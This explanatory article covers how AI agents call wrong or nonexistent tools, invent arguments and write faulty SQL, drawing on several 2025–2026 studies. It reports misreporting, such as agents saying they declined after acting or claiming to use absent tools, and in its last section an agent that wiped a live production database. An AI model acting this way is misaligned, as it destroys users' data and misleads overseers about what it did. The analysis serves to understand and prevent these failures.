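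The test is harsh because the new names shared no content words with the old ones, and the recent models ran with their thinking mode off, so they could not work through the list before answering. The rate also combines calls to absent tools, which a harness would reject, with calls to wrong tools on the list, which may run. Still, a company's internal tools often have names that no model has seen, and a model will then make errors more often than it does on a public benchmark. Several published fixes reduced errors under the original names but increased them under others.

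### Tools that fit the request but not its purpose

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model is much more likely to call an irrelevant tool when the request supplies a value for each of the tool's parameters, and that this match alone causes the increase. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the agent's only tool checks prices of Nintendo Switch games. The tool can't answer the question, but the request supplies values for both of its parameters, `game_title` and `region`.

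Let $\mathcal{A}_q$ be the set of details in request $q$, such as "Spider-Man" and "Canadian", and $\mathcal{P}_t$ the set of parameters of tool $t$. They call the request and the tool *structurally aligned* if the details and parameters pair off one to one, with none left over on either side. Structural alignment doesn't depend on whether the tool does what the user wants.

Most earlier tests paired requests with irrelevant tools at random, so the details in a request rarely fitted the tool's parameters. Liu, Lin and colleagues built 5,050 cases in which the details did fit. They took a request written for one tool and offered the model another tool with the same parameters but a different subject. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With random pairs, each model tried to call the tool in at most 0.16 percent of cases. With the fitting pairs, the rate ranged from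 10.5 to 41.9 percent. When the researchers added four more parameters to each tool and a matching detail for each to the request, the highest rate reached 90.4 percent.

They also changed how well the request matched the tool's parameters, without changing the tool's purpose. In the Spider-Man case, they could replace `region` with `include_dlc`, which sets whether to include downloadable extras. The request gives no value for this parameter, and the tool no longer has one that accepts "Canadian". Such changes cut wrong calls by 58 percent for Qwen3-8B and 83 percent for Watt-Tool-8B, a model specialised in tool use. The tool was equally irrelevant before and after, so the match itself must have caused many of the wrong calls.

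A call to the wrong tool is hard to catch automatically when the tool exists, the arguments have the right types and the values come from the user's message. In an example from Liu, Lin and colleagues, a user wants a refund, but the agent only has a tool for transferring funds. Both operations need an account and an amount, so a schema check would accept a transfer that the user didn't request.

A needless call to a suitable tool is a different and milder problem. It may waste money or bring in misleading material, but it need not involve anything made up. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let models decide when to search the web before describing people, places and other entities. GPT-5.5 searched in 32 percent of cases and scored 0.85, the same as without any searches. Perfect decisions about when to search would have raised its score to 0.94.

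### Values that nobody supplied

A required argument creates another kind of pressure. Suppose a shop's refund tool has this schema:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "customer_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{5}$"},
   "amount": {"type": "number"}},
 "required": ["customer_id", "amount"]}
```

The pattern says that a customer number consists of "C-" and five digits. A customer writes, "Please refund the 40 euros I paid last week," without giving a number. The agent should ask for it or look it up. If the model goes straight to the refund, the validator treats its possible calls as follows:

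| Arguments in the call | Result of the schema check |
|---|---|
| `{"amount": 40}` | Rejected, because `customer_id` is missing |
| `{"customer_id": 48213, "amount": 40}` | Rejected, because the value is a number instead of a string |
| `{"customer_id": "unknown", "amount": 40}` | Rejected, because the value does not match the pattern |
| `{"customer_id": "C-48213", "amount": 40}` | Accepted, although the model invented the number |

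The validator compares the value with a description of permitted values. It has no access to the conversation, so it cannot check whether the customer gave that number. A stricter schema rejects blanks and placeholders that mark the value as missing, but it still accepts a plausible invented value. An error message such as "`customer_id` is required" may even prompt the model to invent one.

The same gap can appear in a formal definition. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, say that a call to a function $\tilde{f}$ with arguments $a$ contains a parameter error if

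$$a \notin \mathcal{D}_{\tilde{f}},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\tilde{f}}$ is the set of valid arguments for that function. `C-48213` belongs to this set if it contains every correctly formed number. The condition mentions neither the user's request nor the context, although their condition for an unsuitable function mentions both. In their experiments, Healy and colleagues closed the gap by comparing each call with a known correct one and labelling any mismatch a hallucination. An agent at work has no correct call to compare with.

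Looking the number up in the customer database catches only some invented numbers. If 30,000 of the 100,000 possible numbers belong to customers, a randomly invented number has a 30 percent chance of belonging to one. The refund then goes to a stranger's account and no software reports an error. To catch this, the harness has to check where the number came from, for example by requiring that it match the logged-in user's account.

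A result about ordinary factual errors helps explain why models invent such values. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn the format of a birthday from many examples, but it can learn a particular person's birthday only from text that states it. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that after its first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

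A customer number is a more extreme case, because it usually appears nowhere in the training data. Unless the number is in the conversation, the model can only guess the digits and put them in the right format, which is easy to learn.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents stop when a detail is missing. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. In each pair, one task could be completed as written, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as the removal of a necessary detail from the request. To pass the second task, the agent had to refuse or ask for clarification without taking the critical action. Because the tasks were paired, an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything.

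The researchers tested 17 models. Some pairs matched a full version of a task with one that was missing a detail. When a model completed the full version, it also handled the incomplete one correctly between 36.9 percent of the time (Gemini 3 Flash) and 76.1 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with a median of 64.3 percent. Each category had only 30 to 39 pairs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

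Failures on this test include more than invented values. Across all eight categories of problem, agents stopped without explaining why in 17.8 percent of the runs that called for restraint, and carried on as though nothing were wrong in 19.7 percent. In another 2.6 percent, they took the action and then told the user that they had declined. The rate of invented arguments must therefore be lower than the failure rate, but the results do not show by how much.

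### The Reasoning Trap experiments

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they act. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that more reasoning makes a model less likely to notice that a tool is missing.

Its test, SimpleToolHalluBench, uses 296 tools for purposes such as web search, transport, finance and health care. For each tool, the model ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests that could be answered only with that tool. Two annotators reviewed the requests, and a third settled disagreements. They removed any that a model could partly answer from general knowledge. The requests go with two conditions:

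- In the *no-tool* condition, the agent has no tools and the request names the missing one. For example, it asks the agent to use `get_restaurant_address` to find a certain restaurant.
- In the *distractor-tool* condition, the agent has one unsuitable tool. The request describes a task without naming a tool.

The correct response in both conditions is to say that the necessary tool is unavailable. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses and counted a hallucination if the agent used or claimed to have an unavailable tool, made one up, or answered the question directly. When asked for the restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B said it had used the tool and gave an address in "Foodville, USA".

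That reply contains no call that a harness could run, so the no-tool rate covers fabricated answers as well as imagined tools. Because the request names the tool, this condition also tests whether the model accepts a false premise more than whether it invents a name.

The central experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic collection of problems that require several tool calls. Two runs used the same data, reward and settings, but one trained the model to call tools directly and the other required it to write out its reasoning first.

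| Model | No-tool rate (%) | Distractor-tool rate (%) | Score on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After training without a reasoning step | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| After training with a reasoning step | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Training without reasoning raised the no-tool rate by 6.6 percentage points, and training with reasoning raised it by 55.4. This is strong evidence that training with reasoning caused the second increase, but it doesn't show which part of that training was responsible. The model that reasoned also learned far more from the tasks, as its SynTool score shows. The extra hallucinations could come from the reasoning itself or from how thoroughly the model learned to keep calling tools until it had an answer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare versions with equal SynTool scores.

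Other results rule out two simpler explanations, that the model forgot how to follow instructions or that it got worse at using tools. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Overexposure to tool tasks cannot be the whole explanation either, because training the original model on school-style mathematics problems, with no tools involved, also raised both hallucination rates.

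Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar difference. The no-tool rate was 74.3 percent for a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way and 34.8 percent for the ordinary version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 96.3 and 62.5 percent. These comparisons are weaker because the models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training.

It is less clear what happens inside the model. Training on mathematics changed its internal representations of tool requests much more than its representations of mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that reasoning training disrupts tool handling as a side effect. But in the model trained on SynTool, both sets of representations changed by similar amounts. Disruption limited to subjects outside the training data cannot explain that result.

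### When scoring rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues suggest why training might teach a model to guess. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Asking for clarification also earns zero, so an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the customer number correctly would still score higher on average by guessing than by asking.

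Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. An evaluator picks a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 90 percent, an error costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident.

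Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong. One of the nine, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's fix for a software problem passes a set of tests. The mathematics shows how a model should behave to maximise its score. How strongly these benchmarks shape the way companies train their models is a separate, empirical question.

The training runs in *The Reasoning Trap* fit the argument well. Every SynTool task comes with the tools needed to solve it, so declining is never the right response. The training method, called GRPO, samples several responses to the same task and compares their rewards. A response with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

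$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one response declines and another reaches the right answer by a lucky guess, the guess gains and the refusal loses. The mathematics problems all have answers too, which may be why training on them had a similar effect.

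However, the incentive to guess alone cannot explain the gap between 41.4 and 90.2 percent, because both runs used the same reward. Reasoning may have helped the model learn whatever behaviour was rewarded, including never giving up. That would fit its higher SynTool score, but no experiment has tested this directly. Training a model to decline reduces these errors but makes it somewhat worse at ordinary tool use.

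### Larger and more recent models

The largest differences come from a small model in a training experiment. *The Reasoning Trap* also tested finished models available with and without reasoning, and the differences were mostly much smaller. The first two models in the table were each tested with thinking mode off and on, while the others are pairs of separately released versions. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without reasoning, then with it.

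| Model | No-tool rate (%) | Distractor-tool rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (July 2025 versions) | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 versions) | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

All twelve comparisons go in the same direction, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the no-tool increase for Qwen3-8B is about four more failures in 296 requests, too few to mean much alone. The big increases are in the distractor-tool rate for Qwen3-8B and the no-tool rate for Qwen3-4B. The largest models have low no-tool rates even with reasoning, so the jump to 90.2 percent is a poor guide to their behavior.

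Liu, Lin and colleagues found that turning on thinking mode reduced wrong calls in a sample of cases where an irrelevant tool fitted the request, from 47.2 to 30.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8 to 29.2 percent for Qwen3-14B. Their study and *The Reasoning Trap* probably disagree because they count different things. Liu, Lin and colleagues counted only attempts to call a tool, while *The Reasoning Trap* also counted direct answers and imaginary tools. Its distractor-tool rate for Qwen3-8B without thinking was 36.2 percent, whereas in the other study the same model almost never called a randomly chosen irrelevant tool. Many of the failures in *The Reasoning Trap* were therefore probably not calls to the distractor. Thinking may help a model reject an unsuitable tool but also make it more likely to produce an answer in some other way.

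*AgentAbstain* gives better evidence about leading commercial models, although the newest it tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. One of its categories removes a tool that the task needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly declined all the tasks in this category that they had completed with the tool available. The median rate of correct refusal across the 17 models was 81.7 percent, compared with 64.3 percent when a detail was missing. Models thus seem to notice a missing tool more reliably than a missing detail.

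Newer models do not always decline correctly more often. OpenAI's GPT-5 declined correctly in 85.7 percent of these cases, GPT-5.1 in 46.4 percent, GPT-5.4 in 87.5 percent and GPT-5.5 in 77.8 percent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so some of the differences between model versions may be noise. Across all the categories, a model that completed the full version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop when it should on the altered version.

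Developers often judge tool use by *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark that rewards declining to call a tool. In its fourth version, 1,124 of the 5,106 items belong to two "irrelevance" categories, in which no available function suits the request, according to *bfcl v4*, a page in the documentation of the model-testing toolkit EvalScope. These items partly correct the incentive to guess. But Liu, Lin and colleagues list the leaderboard among tests that typically pair requests and tools at random. A model can pass such an item by noticing that the request's details do not fit the tool's parameters, but may still search for a PlayStation game with a tool for the Nintendo Switch.

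## Incorrect SQL

An agent can choose the right database tool, fill in every required argument and still write a query that requests the wrong data. The tool's schema treats the query as a single string, so only the database checks its contents. The database rejects invalid syntax and unknown names, but it cannot check whether a valid query answers the user's question.

### From a question to a query

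Suppose the manager of a shop asks how many active customers placed an order in 2025. One correct query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.status = 'A'
  AND o.ordered_at >= '2025-01-01'
  AND o.ordered_at < '2026-01-01';
```

The model first has to match the words of the question to tables and columns, a step called *schema linking*. Here "active" corresponds to the `status` column in the `customers` table, and "placed an order" corresponds to the `orders` table. A model that has not seen the schema has to guess the names and may invent an `is_active` column or an `active_customers` table.

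The model then has to connect the tables and choose the conditions. A *join* pairs rows from two tables that share a value, in this case the customer's number. A *filter*, which follows the word `WHERE`, keeps only the rows that meet a condition. This shop stores an active customer's `status` as `A`. If the schema describes that column only as text, the model may write `'active'`, a value that appears nowhere in the table.

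Finally, the model has to write the statement in the database's dialect. MySQL has a `YEAR()` function, for example, but SQLite does not. Omitting a single keyword can also make the result wrong. Without `DISTINCT`, the query would count a customer once for every order.

A model may make all these decisions in a single pass, but many systems separate them. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. Software first narrows the schema to the relevant tables and looks up some stored values, then the model writes the query, and a last stage checks for errors.

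### Schema errors and logic errors

*Before Generation, Align it!* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides SQL hallucinations into two groups of three types each. *Schema-based* hallucinations misrepresent the structure or contents of the database. *Logic-based* hallucinations misuse joins, clauses or calculations. The last column of the table shows how a database usually responds.

| Type | Share (%) | Example | Result |
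|---|---|---|---|
| Schema contradiction | 30 | Looks for `language` in a table of card sets, though another table holds it | Error |
| Attribute overanalysis | 49 | Returns the tallest player's height as well as the name | Runs |
| Value misrepresentation | 24 | Searches for `blue` and `M` where the data has `Blue` and `Male` | Runs, often finding nothing |
| Join redundancy | 15 | Joins a table that a question about chemical bonds does not need | Runs |
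| Clause abuse | 25 | Adds a needless `GROUP BY` when looking for the most valuable post | Usually runs |
| Mathematical delusion | 17 | Calls an imaginary function, `DIVIDE` | Error |

The first three types are schema-based. The shares add up to 160 percent, presumably because one query can contain several errors. *Why, Where, How* (2026) likewise found 1,160 errors in 549 wrong queries. Only 20 percent of those queries had a single error, so correcting one error would usually leave the query wrong.

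The most common type in the table is also the mildest. A benchmark marks the query with the extra height column as a failure because its result differs from the expected one, but the user still learns who the tallest player is. A total count of these hallucinations therefore overstates the harm.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, use four classes in a study of Oracle, a database system common in large companies:

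- A *phantom identifier* is a table or column name that does not exist, such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY` where the real table is `ORDERS`.
- A *column-table mismatch* takes a real column from the wrong table, such as a customer's name from the table of order lines.
- *Dialect confusion* is the use of another system's syntax, such as Microsoft's `TOP n` where Oracle requires `FETCH FIRST n ROWS ONLY`.
- A *structural reasoning error* is a faulty calculation or condition in a query whose names and syntax are valid.

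Oracle rejects phantom identifiers, mismatched columns and foreign syntax. It normally runs a query with a reasoning error and returns a wrong result.

This scheme has no class for an invented stored value such as `'active'`. Since the names and syntax are valid, the value would count as a reasoning error by elimination. But the model may have reasoned correctly and only lacked a fact about the data. The difference matters because someone can supply a missing fact, whereas a model that groups its totals wrongly needs different help.

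Databases also accept some names that do not exist. Shen and colleagues found that SQLite treats an unknown column name in quotation marks as ordinary text. They also found a subtler case, which looks like this in simplified form:

```sql
SELECT * FROM card
WHERE disp_id IN (SELECT disp_id FROM client);
```

The table `client` has no column `disp_id`, but `card` does. SQL allows an inner query to refer to the outer query's columns, so SQLite takes `disp_id` from `card` and compares each card's value with itself, which makes the condition true for every card. Other database systems resolve names the same way, and a `DELETE` with this condition could empty the table.

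### A wrong total from real names

A query can return a wrong number even though every name and value in it is real. Suppose the shop has two orders, one for 100 euros and one for 50. The larger order went out in two parcels and the smaller one in a single parcel. The manager asks for the total value of the orders that have shipped, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
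JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.id;
```

The join produces one row for each matching pair of order and shipment:

| Order | Amount | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | First parcel |
| 1 | 100 | Second parcel |
| 2 | 50 | Only parcel |

The database adds up the middle column and returns 250 instead of 150. In general, if order $i$ has amount $a_i$ and $n_i$ shipments, the query computes

$$\sum_i n_i a_i = 2 \times 100 + 1 \times 50 = 250.$$

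The result is right only if every shipped order has exactly one shipment, which the model never checked. A test on a small database where no order had two shipments would not expose the mistake.

One tempting repair is `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, which gives 150 here. It would fail if two different orders each came to 100 euros, because it would count that amount once. A sound query asks whether a shipment exists and leaves the orders themselves unduplicated:

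```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shipments s
              WHERE s.order_id = o.id);
```

### Benchmark scores and faulty reference answers

The usual way to measure accuracy is to give a model a question and a database, run the query it writes, and compare the result with that of a reference query written by a person. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's query, $y^*$ the reference and $D$ the database, the model scores a point when

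$$\text{Exec}(\hat{y}, D) = \text{Exec}(y^*, D).$$

Spider and the harder BIRD are two widely used benchmarks for generating SQL from plain-language questions. BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions about 11 databases. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) reports that the AskData system scored 81.95 percent on BIRD's test questions in 2025, compared with 92.96 percent for human experts. Scores can drop sharply on company databases. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 91.2 percent on the original Spider but 21.3 percent on Spider 2.0, which uses much larger schemas.

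All these scores depend on reference queries, many of which are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev (an official subset of BIRD's development set) and the part of Spider 2.0-Snow with public answers. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 examined every example by running test queries against the database. People with SQL expertise then checked each problem it reported and looked for similar ones elsewhere. The audit found faults in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8 percent) and 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8 percent).

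Many of the faults resemble errors that the models make. Four reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow counted rows more than once after a join or a similar operation, as in the shipment example. Another passed a latitude and a longitude to a function in the wrong order. In BIRD, the reference query for a question about grades 1 to 12 used enrolment for "K-12", which includes kindergarten. More than half of the faulty examples in each collection involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema.

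The audit also counted ambiguous questions as faulty, including some whose reference query reflects a reasonable reading, so the error rates do not mean that half of all correct answers receive a zero. To measure the effect on scores separately, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 publicly available systems.

Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The ranking on the original 100 questions correlated strongly with the ranking on the full development set (0.85) but weakly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32). With 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two systems could be chance, but the changes are large enough to make the original leaderboard a poor guide to which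 system is best.

Faulty data can also hide errors in a query. In six of the 100 examples, Jin and Zhu had to add or change rows because the wrong query would otherwise have returned the same result as the corrected one.

### Where generated queries go wrong

The largest error analysis here, by Shen and colleagues, covers 4,602 incorrect queries. Four systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models from 2024, generated the queries from questions in Spider and BIRD. Three researchers labelled the errors in rounds and settled disagreements by discussion, which took about 840 hours of work. They sorted the errors into 27 types in seven categories.

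One study classed 26.0 percent of the SQL errors it examined as independent of the user's intent, meaning that they could be spotted without reading the question. For instance, a query might search for the status `legal` in a column that permits only `Legal`, `Banned` and similar values. Another 30.9 percent were semantic errors, in which the model misunderstood the question or the schema. Software can look for intent-independent errors with fixed rules, but to find semantic errors it needs some account of what the user meant.

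Error messages reveal few of the mistakes that current systems make. In a pilot experiment in *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only 3 percent of incorrect queries raised an error when they ran. An agent that revises a query only after an error message would not revise the other 97 percent.

Asking a model to review every query can create errors. Hong and colleagues found that a model told to correct a query often changes it even if it was already right. Shen and colleagues tested five existing repair methods, which fixed between 75 and 161 of 690 wrong queries but introduced between 4 and 55 new errors.

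Both of those studies examined finished queries. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) looked at how errors appear as a query grows. They split the reference queries for 500 BIRD questions into 1,384 steps that could each run alone. For example, an early step might list all customers, a later one keep only active customers, and the last count those who ordered in 2025. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each step, and five models from OpenAI and Anthropic then wrote SQL for every question.

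A program labelled the results with the six types of Qu and colleagues. For each type $h$, the researchers compared two probabilities:

$$P(h \text{ in the final query} \mid h \text{ in an earlier step})$$

$$P(h \text{ in the final query} \mid h \text{ in no earlier step})$$

An error is *recurrent* if its type also appeared in an earlier step and *emergent* if it appeared only in the final query. For most types, the probability of a recurrent error was higher than that of an emergent one. A model that used an unsupported column name in a simple step was thus more likely to make an error of that type in the full query. Clause abuse, however, was comparatively likely to appear for the first time in the final query, possibly because longer queries have more places for an unnecessary clause.

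In one condition the models did not see their earlier answers, so they cannot have copied recurrent errors from them. A likelier cause is something the steps share, such as a misleading column name. When the models did see the earlier questions and answers, recurrence was higher in most comparisons and emergence was lower. This is consistent with models repeating their own mistakes, but the study did not test this. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 38.3 percent without the history and 37.6 percent with it.

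The labels are rough because the program flagged any join or clause that the reference query lacked, even if the model's query gave the same result. The reference queries also came from the collection in which Jin and Zhu found faults in half the examples. The five models date from 2023 to 2025, so their accuracy of 33 to 43 percent is a poor guide to the accuracy of the newest models. The relationship between early and late errors is more informative than the error counts.

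### Supplying the schema

A model cannot know the table and column names in a private database, so developers can put them in the prompt, which researchers call *schema grounding*. Mishra and colleagues measured its effect with 500 questions about a sample database of customers, orders and suppliers, using GPT-4o-mini to write the queries and a live Oracle system to run them.

The researchers compared several setups. In one, the model saw only the question. In another, it also saw a human-written description of the schema. In the full version of their own system, SAL, software read the current table and column names from the database, selected those that seemed relevant, and checked the model's query before running it.

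| Outcome of 500 queries | No schema | Schema written by hand | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 11 | 310 | 313 |
| Wrong result, no error | 1 | 165 | 174 |
| Error message | 488 | 25 | 13 |

Without the schema, only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct. In a sample of 50 failed queries, 41 had a phantom identifier, 7 took a column from the wrong table and 2 used the wrong dialect. Accuracy rose to 62.6 percent with SAL and 62.0 percent with the handwritten description, so most of the benefit came from showing the model the names. But with SAL, nobody has to update the description when the database changes.

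The table also shows that silent wrong results rose from 1 to 174 with SAL. When the model was given no names, 11 of the 12 queries that ran were correct, compared with 313 of 487 (64 percent) with SAL. Grounding made the system far more useful, but it also removed most of the error messages that users had relied on to spot wrong queries.

SAL's check explains why it misses these cases. It looks at each reference of the form `table.column`. If $R$ is the set of such references in a query and $R_{\text{bad}}$ the subset that do not match the live schema, the query's *hallucination index* is

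$$\frac{|R_{\text{bad}}|}{|R|}.$$

A query with one invented reference out of four has an index of 0.25. SAL automatically repairs some near misses, such as changing `O.ORDERDATE` to `O.O_ORDERDATE`, and sends other bad references back to the model with a list of valid columns. But the shipment query that returned 250 has an index of zero, because `amount`, `order_id` and `id` all exist.

SAL got 96 percent of the simple questions right and 95 percent of the medium ones, but only 40.7 percent of the complex ones. Mishra and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70 percent of the silent failures came from totals calculated at the wrong level, for example because the model left a column out of the GROUP BY clause, which can happen even when it knows the column names.

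These percentages are for a small model from 2024, so they don't show how accurate current agents are. The database also had only eight tables, which made table selection easier, and the team that wrote the questions designed SAL's table selection with that database in mind. Selection would be harder at a company with hundreds of similarly named tables.

### Supplying the meaning of the data

A schema names tables and columns but often leaves out what a business means by those names. "Revenue" might include or exclude cancelled orders. An inventory table might record the full stock every day, so adding up a month of rows would count the same goods about thirty times. A *semantic layer* describes such rules, including how to calculate each measure and which tables to use for which questions.

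Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested a semantic layer written as a short document. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 100 questions about a retail database, once with the schema alone and once with the document as well. Each model had one attempt per question. Accuracy ranged from 45.5 to 50.5 percent with the schema alone and from 67.7 to 68.7 percent with the document added. The differences between the models were not statistically significant in either condition, so the information in the document mattered more than the choice of model.

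Both researchers work for Cube, a company that sells semantic-layer software. The size of the gain depends on how well the document covers the questions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite supporting results from a 2023 experiment with BIRD, in which a one-sentence hint with each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88 to 54.89 percent. The same hints raised the accuracy of human experts from 72.37 to 92.96 percent. People gained about as much as the model, which suggests that the hints contained facts that the schema alone does not reveal.

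Nearly a third of the answers in the 2026 test were wrong even with the document, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. A model can read a rule and still apply it incorrectly. Some semantic layers therefore generate the SQL themselves from a request for a defined measure, and return an error if the user asks for something outside the definitions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which systems with such a layer usually failed by refusing to answer, while models that wrote SQL directly failed by confidently giving wrong numbers. A refusal is less harmful because the user knows that the answer is missing.

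### Deleting the wrong rows

The accuracy figures so far are for queries that read data. BIRD Mini-Dev contains only `SELECT` statements, and Mishra and colleagues' server blocked any generated statement that would have changed the database. The usual scoring method compares the rows that two queries return, whereas scoring a deletion would require comparing the state of the database afterwards. The figures therefore do not show how often a model would write a wrong `DELETE` or `UPDATE`, although the same kinds of error can occur in those statements too.

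Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers. The `status` column contains `A` for 940 active customers and `I` for 60 inactive ones. The manager asks the agent to delete everyone who is not active, and the model writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE status <> 'active';
```

The operator `<>` means "is not equal to". Neither of the stored codes, `A` and `I`, is equal to `active`, so all 1,000 rows meet the condition. The statement deletes every customer unless a rule elsewhere in the database prevents it.

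The model understood the request and chose the right table and column. Its only error was to invent the stored value. How much harm such a value does depends on the rest of the statement:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE status = 'active'` | Reports 0 active customers |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE status = 'inactive'` | Deletes nobody |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE status <> 'active'` | Deletes all 1,000 |
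| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE status = 'I'` | Deletes the intended 60 |

If an agent invents a value and filters for rows equal to it, the query matches no rows, and the empty result may alert the agent to the mistake. Requests to remove whatever is no longer current, valid or in use can lead the agent to write a "not equal" filter instead, which matches every row when the value is invented.

Showing the model a list of the stored values would have helped, but showing it the column names would not, since it had the right one. The agent could also have found the two codes itself by running `SELECT DISTINCT status FROM customers`. If the column has an enumerated type in PostgreSQL, the database rejects a comparison with `'active'` because that is not a permitted value. Similarly, *SilentProbe* found that bad values sent to web services caused errors when a machine-readable list of permitted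 values existed.

The database's reply would normally include the number of deleted rows. An agent that expected to delete a few dozen could notice that the number was 1,000 and undo the deletion if it had opened a transaction first.

### The July 2026 production database case

An agent can also send a sound command to the wrong database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) describes how, in late July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5 work on a personal website with direct access to the site's live database. The developer allowed the agent to explore the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content without asking first.

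The agent used Prisma, a toolkit with which developers manage changes to a database. Each change has a file, a *migration*, that records it. To work out what structure a series of migrations produces, Prisma can replay them in a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties beforehand. The agent ran a command of this form:

```sh
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "<live database>"
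```

Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. According to Antipov, this reset all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, along with its users, reviews and other records. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Most of the content could later be restored or rebuilt from backups and other sources.

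The developer's own account supports the outline. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the start of the developer's Reddit post, in which the developer says that Claude wiped the entire database within ten minutes. The developer adds that older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, had worked on the same project without doing so. The entry dates the event to 28 July and confirms that the developer had granted access to the live system. However, it says only that Claude "reportedly" caused the incident, and the published accounts appear to rest on what this one developer posted.

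Antipov writes in the headline that the model confused the live environment with a test environment. The command fits that explanation, but the agent may instead have recognized that the address belonged to the live database and missed that Prisma erases any database it receives as the shadow. The name `migrate diff` suggests a harmless comparison. Either way, the agent acted on a false assumption about the address or the tool. The agent's apology is not enough to tell which, because a model can generate a plausible explanation for a mistake without any record of its cause.

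The two explanations call for different fixes. Clearer labels on database addresses would help an agent that mixes them up, while an agent that misunderstands the tool needs to know what the option does. Prisma's documentation says that `migrate diff` needs a shadow database when it reads a local folder of migrations, and that production systems do not need one. On some hosted services, however, developers have to set up the shadow database and enter its address themselves, which makes the error possible.

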